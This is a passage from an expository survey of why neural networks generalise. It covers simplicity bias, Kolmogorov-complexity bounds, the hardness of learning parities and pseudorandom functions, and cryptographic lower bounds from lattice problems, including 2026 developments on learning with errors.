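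The researchers drew all the weights at random, recorded the resulting table, and repeated this up to ten billion times. Some tables came up again and again, whereas ten billion draws would almost certainly produce no repeats if all tables were equally likely. The probability of the r-th most common table was close to 1/(88.7 × r), so the most common one had a probability of about 1%. If the same curve holds for tables too rare to appear in the sample, the probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. Drawing the weights from a different distribution changed the curve very little.

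To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each table as a string of 128 bits and used a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which splits a string into phrases that can mostly be copied from earlier in the string. The complexity is 7 (log₂ 128) times the number of phrases, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. A string of 128 zeros scores 7 by definition. The string 0101… scores 21 because it splits into three phrases, which are a 0, a 1 and one long copy. Every table that came up frequently had low complexity.

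The same preference appeared in training. The network made more mistakes on inputs left out of training when the function it had to learn was more complex. On random tables, it did no better, and sometimes worse, than a learner that picks at random among all the tables that fit the training data, as the no-free-lunch theorems would lead us to expect.

### The coding-theorem argument

A function that many weight settings produce must have a short description. Suppose each weight can take only finitely many values, and let P(f) be the share of all weight settings that produce the function f.

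1. A program can go through every weight setting, record the function it produces, and so calculate P(f) for every f.
2. It can then give each function a code word of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. A function that a quarter of the settings produce gets a code word of two bits.
3. The program together with f's code word is a description of f. If the program takes C bits, K(f) is at most about log₂(1/P(f)) + C.

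Rearranging gives

P(f) ≤ 2^(C − K(f))

The program would take an extremely long time to run, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. In practice, researchers replace K(f) with a computable measure such as Lempel-Ziv complexity and use the bound 2^(−aK + b), where K is now the computable measure and the constants a and b depend on the network and the measure.

The inequality limits probability only from above, so it implies that complex functions are rare but not that simple functions are common. For example, if a "network" simply stores the table of answers in 128 one-bit weights, every function has a probability of 2^(−128), which satisfies the inequality without any bias. A short program can check whether a string of bits is a palindrome, but the inequality would still hold if a network almost never computed that function. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that such arguments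 don't prove that a network is biased. They mention that one can also derive statistical lower bounds, which imply that a function obtained by random drawing typically has a probability close to the upper limit. But many simple functions could still have probabilities far below the limit, since random drawing would rarely produce them.

The constant C is also a problem. A 128-bit table never needs a description much longer than 128 bits, but a program that describes the network and goes through its weight settings may well be longer than that. If so, the strict inequality only bounds a probability by a number greater than 1. Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that C grows slowly with the number of inputs, while the table doubles with every extra bit. With 20 input bits the table has over a million entries, and C should be small in comparison. The theory is strongest for networks of that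 size, but nobody can test it there by counting, because they can't draw enough random networks to see the same function twice.

The first step also requires a finite number of possible weight settings. A network of fixed size on a computer meets this requirement because the computer rounds every weight, but it is more restrictive for theories about networks of unlimited size.

### A network with a weaker bias

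The 2018 experiment could not show that simplicity bias causes good generalisation, because nobody could change the bias much and observe the effect. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a way to change it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They used the same seven-bit functions and the same Lempel-Ziv measure, but their network had ten layers and tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. If the random weights of such a network are widely spread, the network becomes chaotic, so two nearly identical inputs can produce completely different outputs. As they increased the spread, σ_w, from 1 to 8, the simplicity bias weakened. In networks with ReLU units, the bias barely changed.

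For each target function, they then trained the networks from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the 128 inputs until every training answer was right, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 8 made far more errors than those with σ_w = 1, but both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ tables that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

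The network with σ_w = 8 is still strongly biased toward simple functions by most standards. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it produces the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function. But complex functions are so numerous that this bias isn't enough to make the network likely to produce a simple one. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function's probability falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce a function of any complexity. This is roughly what happened with σ_w = 1.

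Suppose instead that the bias is slightly weaker, and the probability falls as 2^(−0.8K). Each function of 100 bits is then 2⁶⁴ times less likely than each function of 20 bits, but there are 2⁸⁰ times as many of them. In total, the network is therefore 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times as likely to produce a function of 100 bits as one of 20 bits.

Changing σ_w also changes where training starts and how it proceeds, so the difference in test error might have nothing to do with the bias. Mingard and colleagues partly addressed this by predicting the complexity of the trained networks using only how often random weights produce functions of each complexity and how likely such functions are to fit the training data. The prediction leaves out gradient descent, yet it captured the main trends for both values of σ_w.

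They also trained networks on 1,000 images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. Test error rose with σ_w and the number of layers, both of which make the network more chaotic. On MNIST, the advantage of the less chaotic networks shrank when the researchers replaced 25% or 50% of the labels with wrong ones, which made the target more complex. These networks were too large for the full calculation, so the argument for image data relies on the similarity to the seven-bit results.

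### Language models before and after training

Goldblum and colleagues looked for the same bias in language models. They generated number sequences from short formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i using addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, assigned simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

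GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of text, presumably including many simple number sequences, so this result can't separate the network's own bias from what it learned. Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-2 with random weights, using it to generate sequences of two symbols. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. Sequences of length 10 with short blocks were exponentially more likely than others.

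For sequences of length 100, the average complexity was:

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 Base, random weights | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Large, random weights | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

With 100,000 sequences from each source, the difference between 98.36 and 98.00 is far too large to be due to chance. But it is tiny compared with the effect of training, which lowered the average by between 37 and 52. By this measure, GPT-2's preference for simple sequences comes almost entirely from its training text. However, the measure detects only repetition.

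### Small weights and short programs

Musat instead connects networks to Kolmogorov complexity through the size of their weights. Most practitioners use weight decay to keep the weights small. Musat asks how small the weights can be if the network must compute a given function f.

The theorem is about looped transformers, which apply the same layers over and over and can keep extending their working memory. Given enough time, they can run any program. Each weight must be a multiple of some fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum. For p = 2, let S(f) be the smallest possible sum of squared weights, divided by δ², among all such networks that compute f. (Other values of p work in the same way.) Then

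S(f) ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) goes to infinity.

The proof has two halves. A network with N non-zero weights has a sum of at least N, because no non-zero weight is smaller than δ. Listing which connections have non-zero weights describes the network and takes about log₂ N bits per connection. So K(f) is at most about N · log₂ N, and a function with high complexity needs many weights. In the other direction, Musat stores the shortest program for f in the positions of the non-zero weights. A single weight with 1,024 possible positions stores 10 bits. The rest of the network reads the program out and runs it.

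For a program of a million bits, K / log₂ K is about 50,000, but the formulas in Musat's construction give about 375,000 non-zero weights just to store the program. Even for a trillion bits, the construction needs about twice as many weights as K / log₂ K. The two counts agree exactly only in the limit of infinite complexity, and real networks may be far from that limit.

More seriously, as Musat acknowledges, the theorem concerns only the best possible network. It implies that if training found the exact minimum of the usual loss plus a suitably chosen weight penalty, the result would be close to the best possible compression of the data. Gradient descent doesn't generally find that minimum, and the theorem doesn't cover what it finds instead. Weight decay also can't be the whole explanation, because the image networks in the random-label experiment generalised well on true labels without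 it.

Musat also tried to extend the result to random weights, with partly negative results. The analysis considers larger and larger looped networks whose weights are drawn independently. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of getting a network with small weights goes to zero. If that number stays finite, almost none of the networks ever output anything. So the link between small weights and short programs doesn't easily give looped networks the kind of bias that Valle Pérez and colleagues measured in ordinary ones. Musat leaves open whether the first case could still produce some useful bias.

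### Short descriptions that training misses

If training doesn't reliably find short descriptions by itself, the training objective could reward them. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) add up the bits needed to describe a transformer's weights and the bits needed to describe the training labels given the transformer. They prove that for some ways of describing the weights, the smallest possible total approaches the best that any program could achieve, up to a constant, as the transformer gets more layers and a longer context. In the version they tested, weights take fewer bits to describe if they cluster around a few values.

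The test task was to compute the parity of a sequence of bits. Shaw and colleagues also built a solution by hand, using a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, and then compared it with networks trained from random weights:

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ordinary loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
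| Random | description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

Training did not find the shorter description that existed, which generalised perfectly and was over 3,000 times shorter, even when the objective directly rewarded short descriptions. Copying the input is about as simple as a program can be, but a two-layer network trained to do it from random weights also ended with a much longer description than a solution built by hand.

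These failures may come from this particular objective, which seems hard to optimise. In the copying task, the cluster centres had merged into one, so the network lost the benefit of having several. But the ordinarily trained network also failed on longer sequences, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that gradient descent finds the shortest program that fits the data.

### Which kind of simplicity?

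Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, so every experiment here uses a substitute, and the substitutes can be badly wrong. A Lempel-Ziv compressor assigns high complexity to the digits of π and the outputs of a good pseudorandom generator, although short programs can produce both. Valle Pérez and colleagues found signs of the same error in their own experiment, where their network did well on some non-random functions to which Lempel-Ziv gave the highest possible complexity. They conclude that the network's bias must reflect a stronger notion of simplicity than the one they measured.

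Valle Pérez and colleagues tried several other measures on the same functions:

- entropy, which is low when nearly all answers are the same
- the length of the shortest logical formula they could find for the function
- sensitivity, which is the share of one-bit changes to the input that change the answer, plus the same share for two-bit changes

All of the complexity measures correlated with how often random weights produced a function. This makes the result more robust, but also makes it harder to know what networks prefer. The measures disagree about some functions. The string 0101… has maximum entropy and a very short description. A parity function of all seven bits also has a short description, but it is about as sensitive as a random table, because changing one bit always changes the answer and changing two never does. Networks often have trouble learning parity. For images, Mingard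 and colleagues measured how many inputs lie close to a decision boundary. This measures smoothness, and a smooth function needn't have a short program.

Circuit size is another candidate measure of simplicity. An ordinary network does a fixed amount of computation for each input, but a short program may run for a trillion steps. Goldblum and colleagues note that this limit prevents transformers from carrying out many simple algorithms, and that transformers fail on some simple problems with a recursive structure. A small circuit always has a fairly short description, since one can list its connections, but a function with a short description may need an enormous circuit. A preference for small circuits would therefore look like a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity in many experiments. Musat cites a 2025 result by Jacot for non-looped networks, which relates the smallest weights that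 can approximate a function to the size of the smallest circuit that can. I expect circuit size to be a better guide than Kolmogorov complexity for the networks people mostly use.

Sterkenburg objects to the link with Kolmogorov complexity itself. Any prior is a simplicity bias in some language, and Mingard and colleagues found that certain networks share the bias of one popular compression algorithm. Sterkenburg considers this interesting and possibly significant, but sees no reason to think it approximates Solomonoff's universal prior, or to expect the optimality results for Solomonoff induction to apply. The useful question is which data this bias suits. The objection seems right, but it doesn't undermine the experiment with σ_w, which compares two specific biases on specific targets and doesn't depend on either being universal.

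Another view, which researchers debated in 2026, treats deep learning as program synthesis, with the weights encoding an "effective program" that computes the network's function. Inactive units and redundant connections can make this program much simpler than the number of weights suggests. The difference between program and function matters because two networks can compute the same function and still respond differently to further training. A function has low Kolmogorov complexity if any short program computes it, but gradient descent may not reach that program because it can only make small changes to the current weights. The bias toward simple functions may therefore depend on the geometry of the loss, such as how many nearby weight settings work equally well, and match simplicity only because simple programs leave more weights free to vary. This is plausible, but there is no generally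 accepted definition of an effective program.

### Architecture and data augmentation

A general preference for simplicity can't explain why some networks do much better than others on the same data. When Goldblum and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet, a fairly small convolutional network, reached 93.8% test accuracy, and ViT-B/16, a larger transformer, reached 72.0%. On ImageNet, which has far more photographs, the transformer did better, with 81.1% to GoogLeNet's 69.8%. A weighted average of the two networks, with a penalty on the transformer's share, roughly matched the better one on both datasets. They present this average as a single learner that prefers simplicity, but they chose which network to call simple, and they already knew that it suited small datasets.

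Mingard and colleagues deal with such differences by separating the question of why networks with so many weights generalise at all from the question of how to improve a network that already generalises. They offer simplicity bias as an answer only to the first. Valle Pérez and colleagues similarly say that most practical tricks improve accuracy by only a few percent, but the gains are sometimes larger. In the random-label study, data augmentation, weight decay and dropout together raised accuracy on ImageNet by 18 percentage points.

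Design choices can also change the bias. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work on networks that favour complex functions because of their special activation functions, and work showing that transformers' bias towards simplicity is strong enough to make them fail on some noisy datasets. So simplicity bias depends on a network's design, and a stronger bias isn't always better.

### Does the bias come from the architecture or the optimiser?

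Networks with random weights show which functions the architecture favours, but people train networks by gradient descent. If training mostly finds weights that are typical of those that fit the data, the bias towards simple functions comes from the architecture. If it finds unusual weights, the optimiser also contributes to the bias.

Valle Pérez and colleagues compared training with randomly drawing weights on seven-bit functions. Training ended at a given function about as often as they estimated that random weights fitting the data would produce it. But they had to use variants of gradient descent, because the plain version didn't reach zero training error. They also found a sign of a difference on image data. When they matched the spread of their random weights to that of trained networks, their PAC-Bayes bounds on error rose above 50%, which is no better than guessing between two classes.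 They suggest that gradient descent may have a better bias than random drawing.

Later experiments gave conflicting results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted all its training examples, and found that such networks generalised worse than trained ones. This method becomes too slow with more data, so they used at most 32 examples. Yang and co-workers used much more data and a method from physics to estimate how many weight settings reach each accuracy. In many of their tests, typical settings did at least as well as trained ones.

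Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied small image networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. Their algorithm moves between weight settings by flipping a few weights at a time, and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. They used the record of its visits to estimate how many settings produce each combination, including combinations far too rare to find by random sampling. The table shows test accuracy for the smallest of their three networks, with about 76,000 weights. "Typical" means the most common test accuracy among all settings that fit every training image.

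| Training images | MNIST, typical | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, typical | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

A typical setting of the weights that fits 600 MNIST images classifies 75% of new images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so the architecture supplies a large part of the bias without gradient descent. Gradient descent raises accuracy further, but in most cases by fewer percentage points as the data grow. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce.

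The conclusion is less clear if we count errors. On MNIST with 30 images, typical settings made 1.7 times as many errors as trained networks, and with 600 images they made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. We therefore don't know whether the optimiser's contribution would disappear with more data. The experiment also stops at 600 images and covers only two-valued weights.

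If pseudorandom functions exist, gradient descent can't always behave like drawing random weights until they fit the data. Random weights produce such a function with some tiny probability p. Given somewhat more than ln(1/p) examples, random drawing would eventually find weights that generalise, but it would need an astronomical number of draws. Gradient descent can't learn to predict the function in any reasonable time.

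## Short rules that networks fail to learn

A bias towards simple functions doesn't guarantee that training will find every simple function. Ordinary network training fails on large parity functions, although their descriptions are very short. No fast algorithm can learn pseudorandom functions, if they exist.

### Finding a parity by elimination

A parity function on d bits checks a fixed set of positions, called the secret set, and outputs 1 when they contain an odd number of ones. A program for it needs only a short loop and d bits to record which positions are in the set, so a parity function on 100 bits has a Kolmogorov complexity of little more than 100 bits.

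Let s₁ be 1 if position 1 is in the secret set and 0 if it isn't, and likewise for the other positions. Each example then gives a linear equation, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose a learner sees these four examples of a parity on four bits:

| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 0011 | 0 | s₃ + s₄ = 0 |
| 1011 | 1 | s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 1 |

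Adding the last two equations cancels s₃ and s₄ and leaves s₁ = 1. The first equation then gives s₂ = 0, the second gives s₃ = 1, and the third gives s₄ = 1. The secret set is positions 1, 3 and 4.

This is Gaussian elimination, the method mentioned earlier. For 100 bits, it takes roughly a million elementary steps. The learner needs slightly more than d random examples because some repeat information from earlier ones.

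A small network can compute any parity, because the answer depends only on c, the number of ones in the secret positions. For three secret positions, the formula r(c) − 2r(c − 1) + 2r(c − 2) gives 0, 1, 0, 1 as c goes from 0 to 3, where r is a ReLU unit. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) gives a general construction with one hidden layer and only one more unit than there are secret positions.

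### A nearly correct guess gets no credit

Suppose the secret set is positions 1, 3 and 4, and a learner guesses positions 1 and 3. The guess is right whenever bit 4 is 0, which is half the time. Guessing position 2 alone is also right half the time. Barak, Edelman and colleagues point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that any two different parities agree half the time on uniformly random inputs, so a learner's accuracy doesn't indicate which positions are correct until all of them are.

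Gradient descent has the same difficulty. If the labels are +1 and −1, the part of the gradient that depends on them is the average over inputs of the label times g(x), where g depends on the current weights. This average is the correlation between g and the parity. If g stays between −1 and 1, its squared correlations with all 2^d parities add up to at most 1, because the parities are uncorrelated with one another.

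For d = 100, the average squared correlation is therefore at most 2^(−100), and a typical correlation is at most about 10^(−15). An average over a million random examples has a sampling error of about 10^(−3), which is about a trillion times larger than a typical correlation. The network therefore gets almost the same gradient as it would from random labels.

### Kearns's lower bound

A statistical query algorithm learns from averages rather than individual examples. It chooses a function of the input and label and receives the average of that function over all inputs, to within a fixed tolerance. Gradient descent with large batches works roughly like this, because its gradients are averages. In 1998, Michael Kearns proved that for every statistical query algorithm there is some parity function that takes a number of queries exponential in the input length d to learn.

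A counting argument shows why. Suppose the tolerance is 0.001 and every query gets the answer that would be correct for coin-toss labels. This answer is acceptable for every parity whose correlation with the query is at most 0.001. The squared correlations add up to at most 1, so at most a million parities exceed this limit, and the query rules out only those. There are roughly 10^30 parities on 100 bits, so finding the right one takes about 10^24 queries. If we count one query per weight per training step, a network with a billion weights would need about 10^15 steps.

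Servedio notes that researchers can prove such bounds unconditionally, which is rare for results about computing time. Shoshani and Shamir describe two weaknesses. The bound allows an adversary to choose the errors in the answers, whereas sampling errors are random. It is also a worst-case result, so the hard parity may depend on the algorithm. A learner whose first guess is the parity of all 100 bits gets that function right immediately, so the bound doesn't explain why standard training also fails on it.

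Abbe and Boix-Adsera partly closed this gap in 2022 with a symmetry argument. If training treats all input positions alike, secret sets of the same size are equally hard to find, so a network that fails on a typical one fails on all of them. For 100 bits there are about 10^29 secret sets of size 50 but only one of size 100, so the argument doesn't cover the parity of all the bits.

### A proof for every large parity

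Any hardness theorem about one fixed function has to restrict the learner, since a program that always returns that function has nothing to learn. Shoshani and Shamir chose a simple set-up:

- The network has one hidden layer of n ReLU units.
- The starting weights are random, from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ.
- Training takes T steps of perturbed gradient descent. Each step follows the exact gradient over all 2^d inputs, with step size η, and then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.
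- The loss is minus the average of the network's output times the correct label (+1 or −1). A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0, and one that computes the parity has a loss of −1.

Let k be the number of secret positions. If d is at least 30 and

k ≥ 72 · max( ln(6ndσ), ln(5ndσ²(T + 1)) )

then the final loss is within exp(−k/18) of zero, with probability at least

1 − (η√T / 2σ + T + 2) · exp(−k/18)

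This holds for every secret set of size k, including the set of all positions. Suppose a network with 10,000 hidden units is trained on the parity of all 2,000 input bits for a million steps, with σ = 0.01 and η = 0.1. The theorem applies because its condition requires at least 1,658 secret positions, and this example has 2,000. With probability above 1 − 10^(−42), the final loss is within 10^(−48) of zero, although some setting of the weights would reach a loss of −1.

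The proof examines when a hidden unit is active, because the gradient for the unit's weights depends on the correlation between the parity and the unit's on/off pattern. This correlation can be fairly large for special weights. For example, it can be of order 1/√k if all the weights are equal. But Shoshani and Shamir prove that the average squared correlation is below 6 · exp(−k/4) when the weights point in a random direction. For k = 100, a typical correlation is then at most about 10^(−5).

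The derivation starts by writing the squared correlation as an average over two independent inputs, x and y. The chance that a random unit is active on both depends only on the product x · y, so it can be expanded in powers of that product. A parity of k bits is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below k, so the first k terms vanish, and the remaining terms are exponentially small.

At nearly every setting of the weights, the added noise is therefore much larger than the gradient, so training is almost a random walk. It is very unlikely to reach the rare settings where the gradient is large.

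The proof works only if the weights remain about equally likely to point in any direction, which is why it uses an unusual loss and artificial noise. For the more common squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir prove a similar result only for a network with a single ReLU unit. They leave open whether the result holds for ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each gradient from a few sampled examples, but conjecture that parities are hard for an extremely broad class of networks. The constants in the theorem also look loose, since standard networks already fail on parities of moderate size.

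### A contrived network that learns parity

Some networks can learn large parities by SGD. Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that if some algorithm can solve a learning problem in polynomial time, one can construct a polynomial-size network that SGD trains to essentially the same accuracy, using one example per step. The network's starting weights, which don't depend on the function to be learned, make it emulate that algorithm. For parity, it can carry out Gaussian elimination as the examples arrive.

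The construction fails if each gradient is a noisy average over many examples. For any network and any starting weights, Abbe and Sandon prove that the test error is at least

1/2 − (J/σ) · (1/m + c)^(1/4)

where m is the number of examples per batch, σ is the size of the noise, J is the total size of the gradients that the network would get from randomly labelled data, and c is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from the class. For parities on 100 bits, c is 2^(−100). If J/σ is 10 and each batch contains a trillion examples, the error is at least 49%. With batches of a thousand, the bound is below zero and rules nothing out.

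Batch size matters because elimination needs exact equations. A single example supplies one, whereas an average over many examples blurs them together.

Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to train such a network instead of running the other algorithm directly, but their theorem shows that SGD's difficulty in learning parity comes partly from standard architectures and starting weights.

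### Small parities

Standard networks can learn parities with few secret positions. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network, most with one hidden layer or a single unit, on parities of two to four positions hidden among 10, 20 or 30 bits. They tried four learning rates for every combination of settings, and with at least one of them, at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps.

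The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the input length, with an exponent proportional to the number of secret positions. Bounds like Kearns's imply that gradient descent with constant noise can't do much better. There are 27,405 ways to choose 4 positions from 30 but about 155 million ways to choose 15, so networks can succeed when there are few secret positions and still fail when there are many.

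The error typically stayed near 50% for most of the training and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues show that the gradient is slightly different for the secret positions from the start. Training gradually amplifies this difference long before the error changes. A random search could also produce a sudden fall, but it would sometimes succeed almost at once, and none of a million training runs did.

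### Intermediate steps

Parity becomes much easier to learn if the training data include the intermediate steps as well as the answer. Suppose each example lists the running parity, which starts at 0 and flips whenever a secret position contains a 1. If bit 37 is 1 and the running parity flips there, position 37 is secret. Each step depends on at most two bits, the previous running parity and the current bit, so the learner can work out whether each position is secret separately from the others. For 100 bits, 14 random examples are enough to identify all the secret positions with 99% confidence.

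Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, prove the far more general result that a single threshold unit can carry out any polynomial-time computation. The unit appends each output to its input and runs again, much as a language model generates one token at a time. To simulate a circuit with n inputs and s gates, it needs on the order of ns + s² weights and s² steps.

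A learner given every step can find suitable weights quickly, because each step gives a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy. If it is given only the final answers, the problem is hard, assuming there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

Magen and colleagues also trained a single ReLU unit to imitate an image classifier, using records of the classifier's internal activity on CIFAR-10. The unit's output matched the classifier's on about 99% of test images.

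Adding intermediate steps to the training data changes neither the function nor its Kolmogorov complexity. Many texts used to train language models include such steps in worked solutions. But someone who already has a method must write the steps, and in the parity example they reveal the secret set almost directly.

### Wrong labels

Gaussian elimination solves parity only if the labels are correct. Suppose the third label in the four-bit example is wrong, 1 instead of 0. The same calculation then gives positions 2 and 4, wrongly including or excluding three of the four positions. Trying again with different examples until all the labels are correct soon becomes hopeless as the number of examples grows. If 10% of labels are wrong, the chance that 1,000 examples are all correct is about 10^(−46).

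According to Servedio, the fastest known method for noisy parity takes time 2^(O(d / log d)), and most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists. The noise does not make the rule longer, and enough examples still determine it.

### Why no fast learner can predict a pseudorandom function

With pseudorandom functions, even perfect labels don't help. Suppose someone had a fast learner that could predict the values of such a function with 51% accuracy. They could use it to distinguish pseudorandom functions from truly random ones:

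1. Take an unknown function that is either pseudorandom, with a randomly chosen key, or truly random.
2. Run the learner on examples of the function to get a prediction rule.
3. Test the rule on about 93,000 fresh inputs.
4. Answer "pseudorandom" if the rule is right more than 50.5% of the time, and "random" otherwise.

If the function is truly random, its values on fresh inputs are new coin tosses, so the rule's expected accuracy is 50%. By Hoeffding's inequality, its accuracy on the test exceeds 50.5% less than 1% of the time. If the function is pseudorandom, the rule scores 50.5% or lower less than 1% of the time. The procedure therefore distinguishes pseudorandom from truly random functions quickly and almost always correctly, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

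Servedio notes that Valiant already made this observation in 1984. It applies even if the learner can choose its own inputs, and to any network that people can train in a reasonable time, including Abbe and Sandon's, which matches only algorithms that are already fast. A modest number of examples determines the function, so the only obstacle is computing time.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) concludes that Kolmogorov complexity is not by itself an adequate foundation for computational learning, partly because it ignores running time. Limiting the running time of the program that describes the data doesn't solve the problem, because a pseudorandom function has a short, fast program that takes too long to find from the data.

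### From secret codes to small networks

Kearns and Valiant found functions that are hard to learn in public-key encryption, where anyone can encode a message but only the owner of a secret key can decode it. An eavesdropper can collect as many pairs of coded and original messages as they like by encoding their own messages. These pairs are labelled examples of the decoding function, so an algorithm that learned that function quickly would break the code.

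Kearns and Valiant also made the hard function simpler. Decoding involves a long chain of multiplications, part of which uses only the coded message. They added the results of that part to the input, so a much shallower circuit can do the decoding. Learning is no easier, because the eavesdropper can also calculate those results.

Later work extended such results to small networks:

- Klivans and Sherstov (2009) proved that it is hard to learn rules that require several linear inequalities to hold at once, if certain problems about lattices are hard.
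- Daniely and Vardi (2021) covered shallow ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs. They assumed that local pseudorandom generators exist, which stretch a short random string into a longer one using only a few input bits for each output bit.
- Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram (2021) proved that even quantum computers can't learn constant-depth circuits of threshold units in polynomial time, if a problem called ring learning with errors is hard for them.

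*Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, November 2026) proves a similar result for ReLU networks with two hidden layers, using an assumption about general lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. One of the two problems in the assumption, GapSVP, is to decide whether the shortest distance between two lattice points is at most 1 or greater than some larger number. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) reports that the fastest known algorithm for GapSVP takes time exponential in the number of dimensions.

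Learning with errors (LWE), a problem that resembles noisy parity, links lattices to learning. The learner has to find a secret list of numbers from linear equations modulo q, each with a small random error. Regev showed in 2005 that a fast method for solving random LWE problems would give a fast quantum algorithm for approximating lattice problems, even in the worst case.

Qian replaces the random errors with rounding. An input is a large table of numbers, and the function combines it with a secret list, rounds the results down and adds them up modulo q. Rounding discards information, as noise does, but the same input always gets the same label. One hidden layer rounds the results, and the other does the final reduction modulo q.

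With the labels scaled between 0 and 1, always predicting the average label gives a squared loss of about 1/12. Qian proves that if a polynomial-time learner could reach a loss of 1/100, with probability at least 2/3, for every non-zero secret list, it would yield a fast quantum algorithm for the lattice problems. Exhaustive search needs only a number of examples proportional to the length of the secret list.

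The networks are small only in that their size grows polynomially. With Qian's parameters, a secret list of ten numbers requires inputs of more than 10^178 numbers. The theorem therefore describes how difficulty grows with size and doesn't apply directly to any network anyone could build.

### Unproved assumptions, and what happened to them in 2026

Hardness results that cover every fast learner have to rely on an unproven assumption. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Servedio explains that a fast algorithm could then find a small circuit that fits any data a small circuit can fit. By the finite-class bound, that circuit would also predict new data well, given enough examples. A proof that small circuits are hard to learn would therefore prove P ≠ NP, which nobody has done. The cryptographic assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP because they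 require problems to be hard on typical instances as well as in the worst case.

In August 2026, Daniel Simon announced a quantum algorithm that would have solved some versions of LWE in polynomial time and undermined results like Qian's. *Beyond LWE* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that other researchers found a false step within days, and that later analyses showed the algorithm can't work as specified. Simon has not withdrawn the claim. Chen withdrew a similar claim about LWE in 2024 after others found a bug.

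On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that did weaken one assumption. An AI system discovered the algorithm, which applies to lattices with additional algebraic structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, some of whose members Anthropic had briefed, describes it in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The algorithm solves some versions of ring learning with errors in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n). For n = 1,024, that is about 2^100 steps, compared with 2^1,024 for a method that takes 2^n steps.

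Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that if the result was correct, people could no longer consider these structured problems hard for quantum computers. A later update, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, qualifies this by adding that the running time also grows exponentially with the lattice's rank, another measure of its size.

This makes the 2021 theorem of Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram less convincing but doesn't refute the theorem's assumption, which excludes only polynomial-time algorithms. Qian's result uses general lattices, for which Anthropic reported no better quantum attack. Anthropic also found no improvement for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

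*Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (Lin and Vasudevan, 2026) proves that LWE with very small errors can be solved in somewhat less than exponential time, even with few examples. The saving is modest, since the leading term in the running time is still about 2^(n/6) for a secret of n numbers and q around a billion. The errors in Qian's proof grow with the length of the secret, so they are too large for this algorithm.

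*Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch* (2026) gives an attack on local pseudorandom generators that works only for specially designed patterns of connections between input and output bits. The attack doesn't affect generators with random connections. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), which studies learning from intermediate steps, relies on both local generators and the hardness of lattice problems.

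### Why natural data need not contain such functions

If their assumptions hold, these theorems show that some functions that small networks can compute are too hard for any fast learner to find, but they don't show that recognising cats is one of them. Cryptographers design pseudorandom functions so that partial information about the key is useless, whereas photographs contain many useful partial clues. A learner that detects pointed ears can already guess "cat" more accurately, and it can keep improving one clue at a time.

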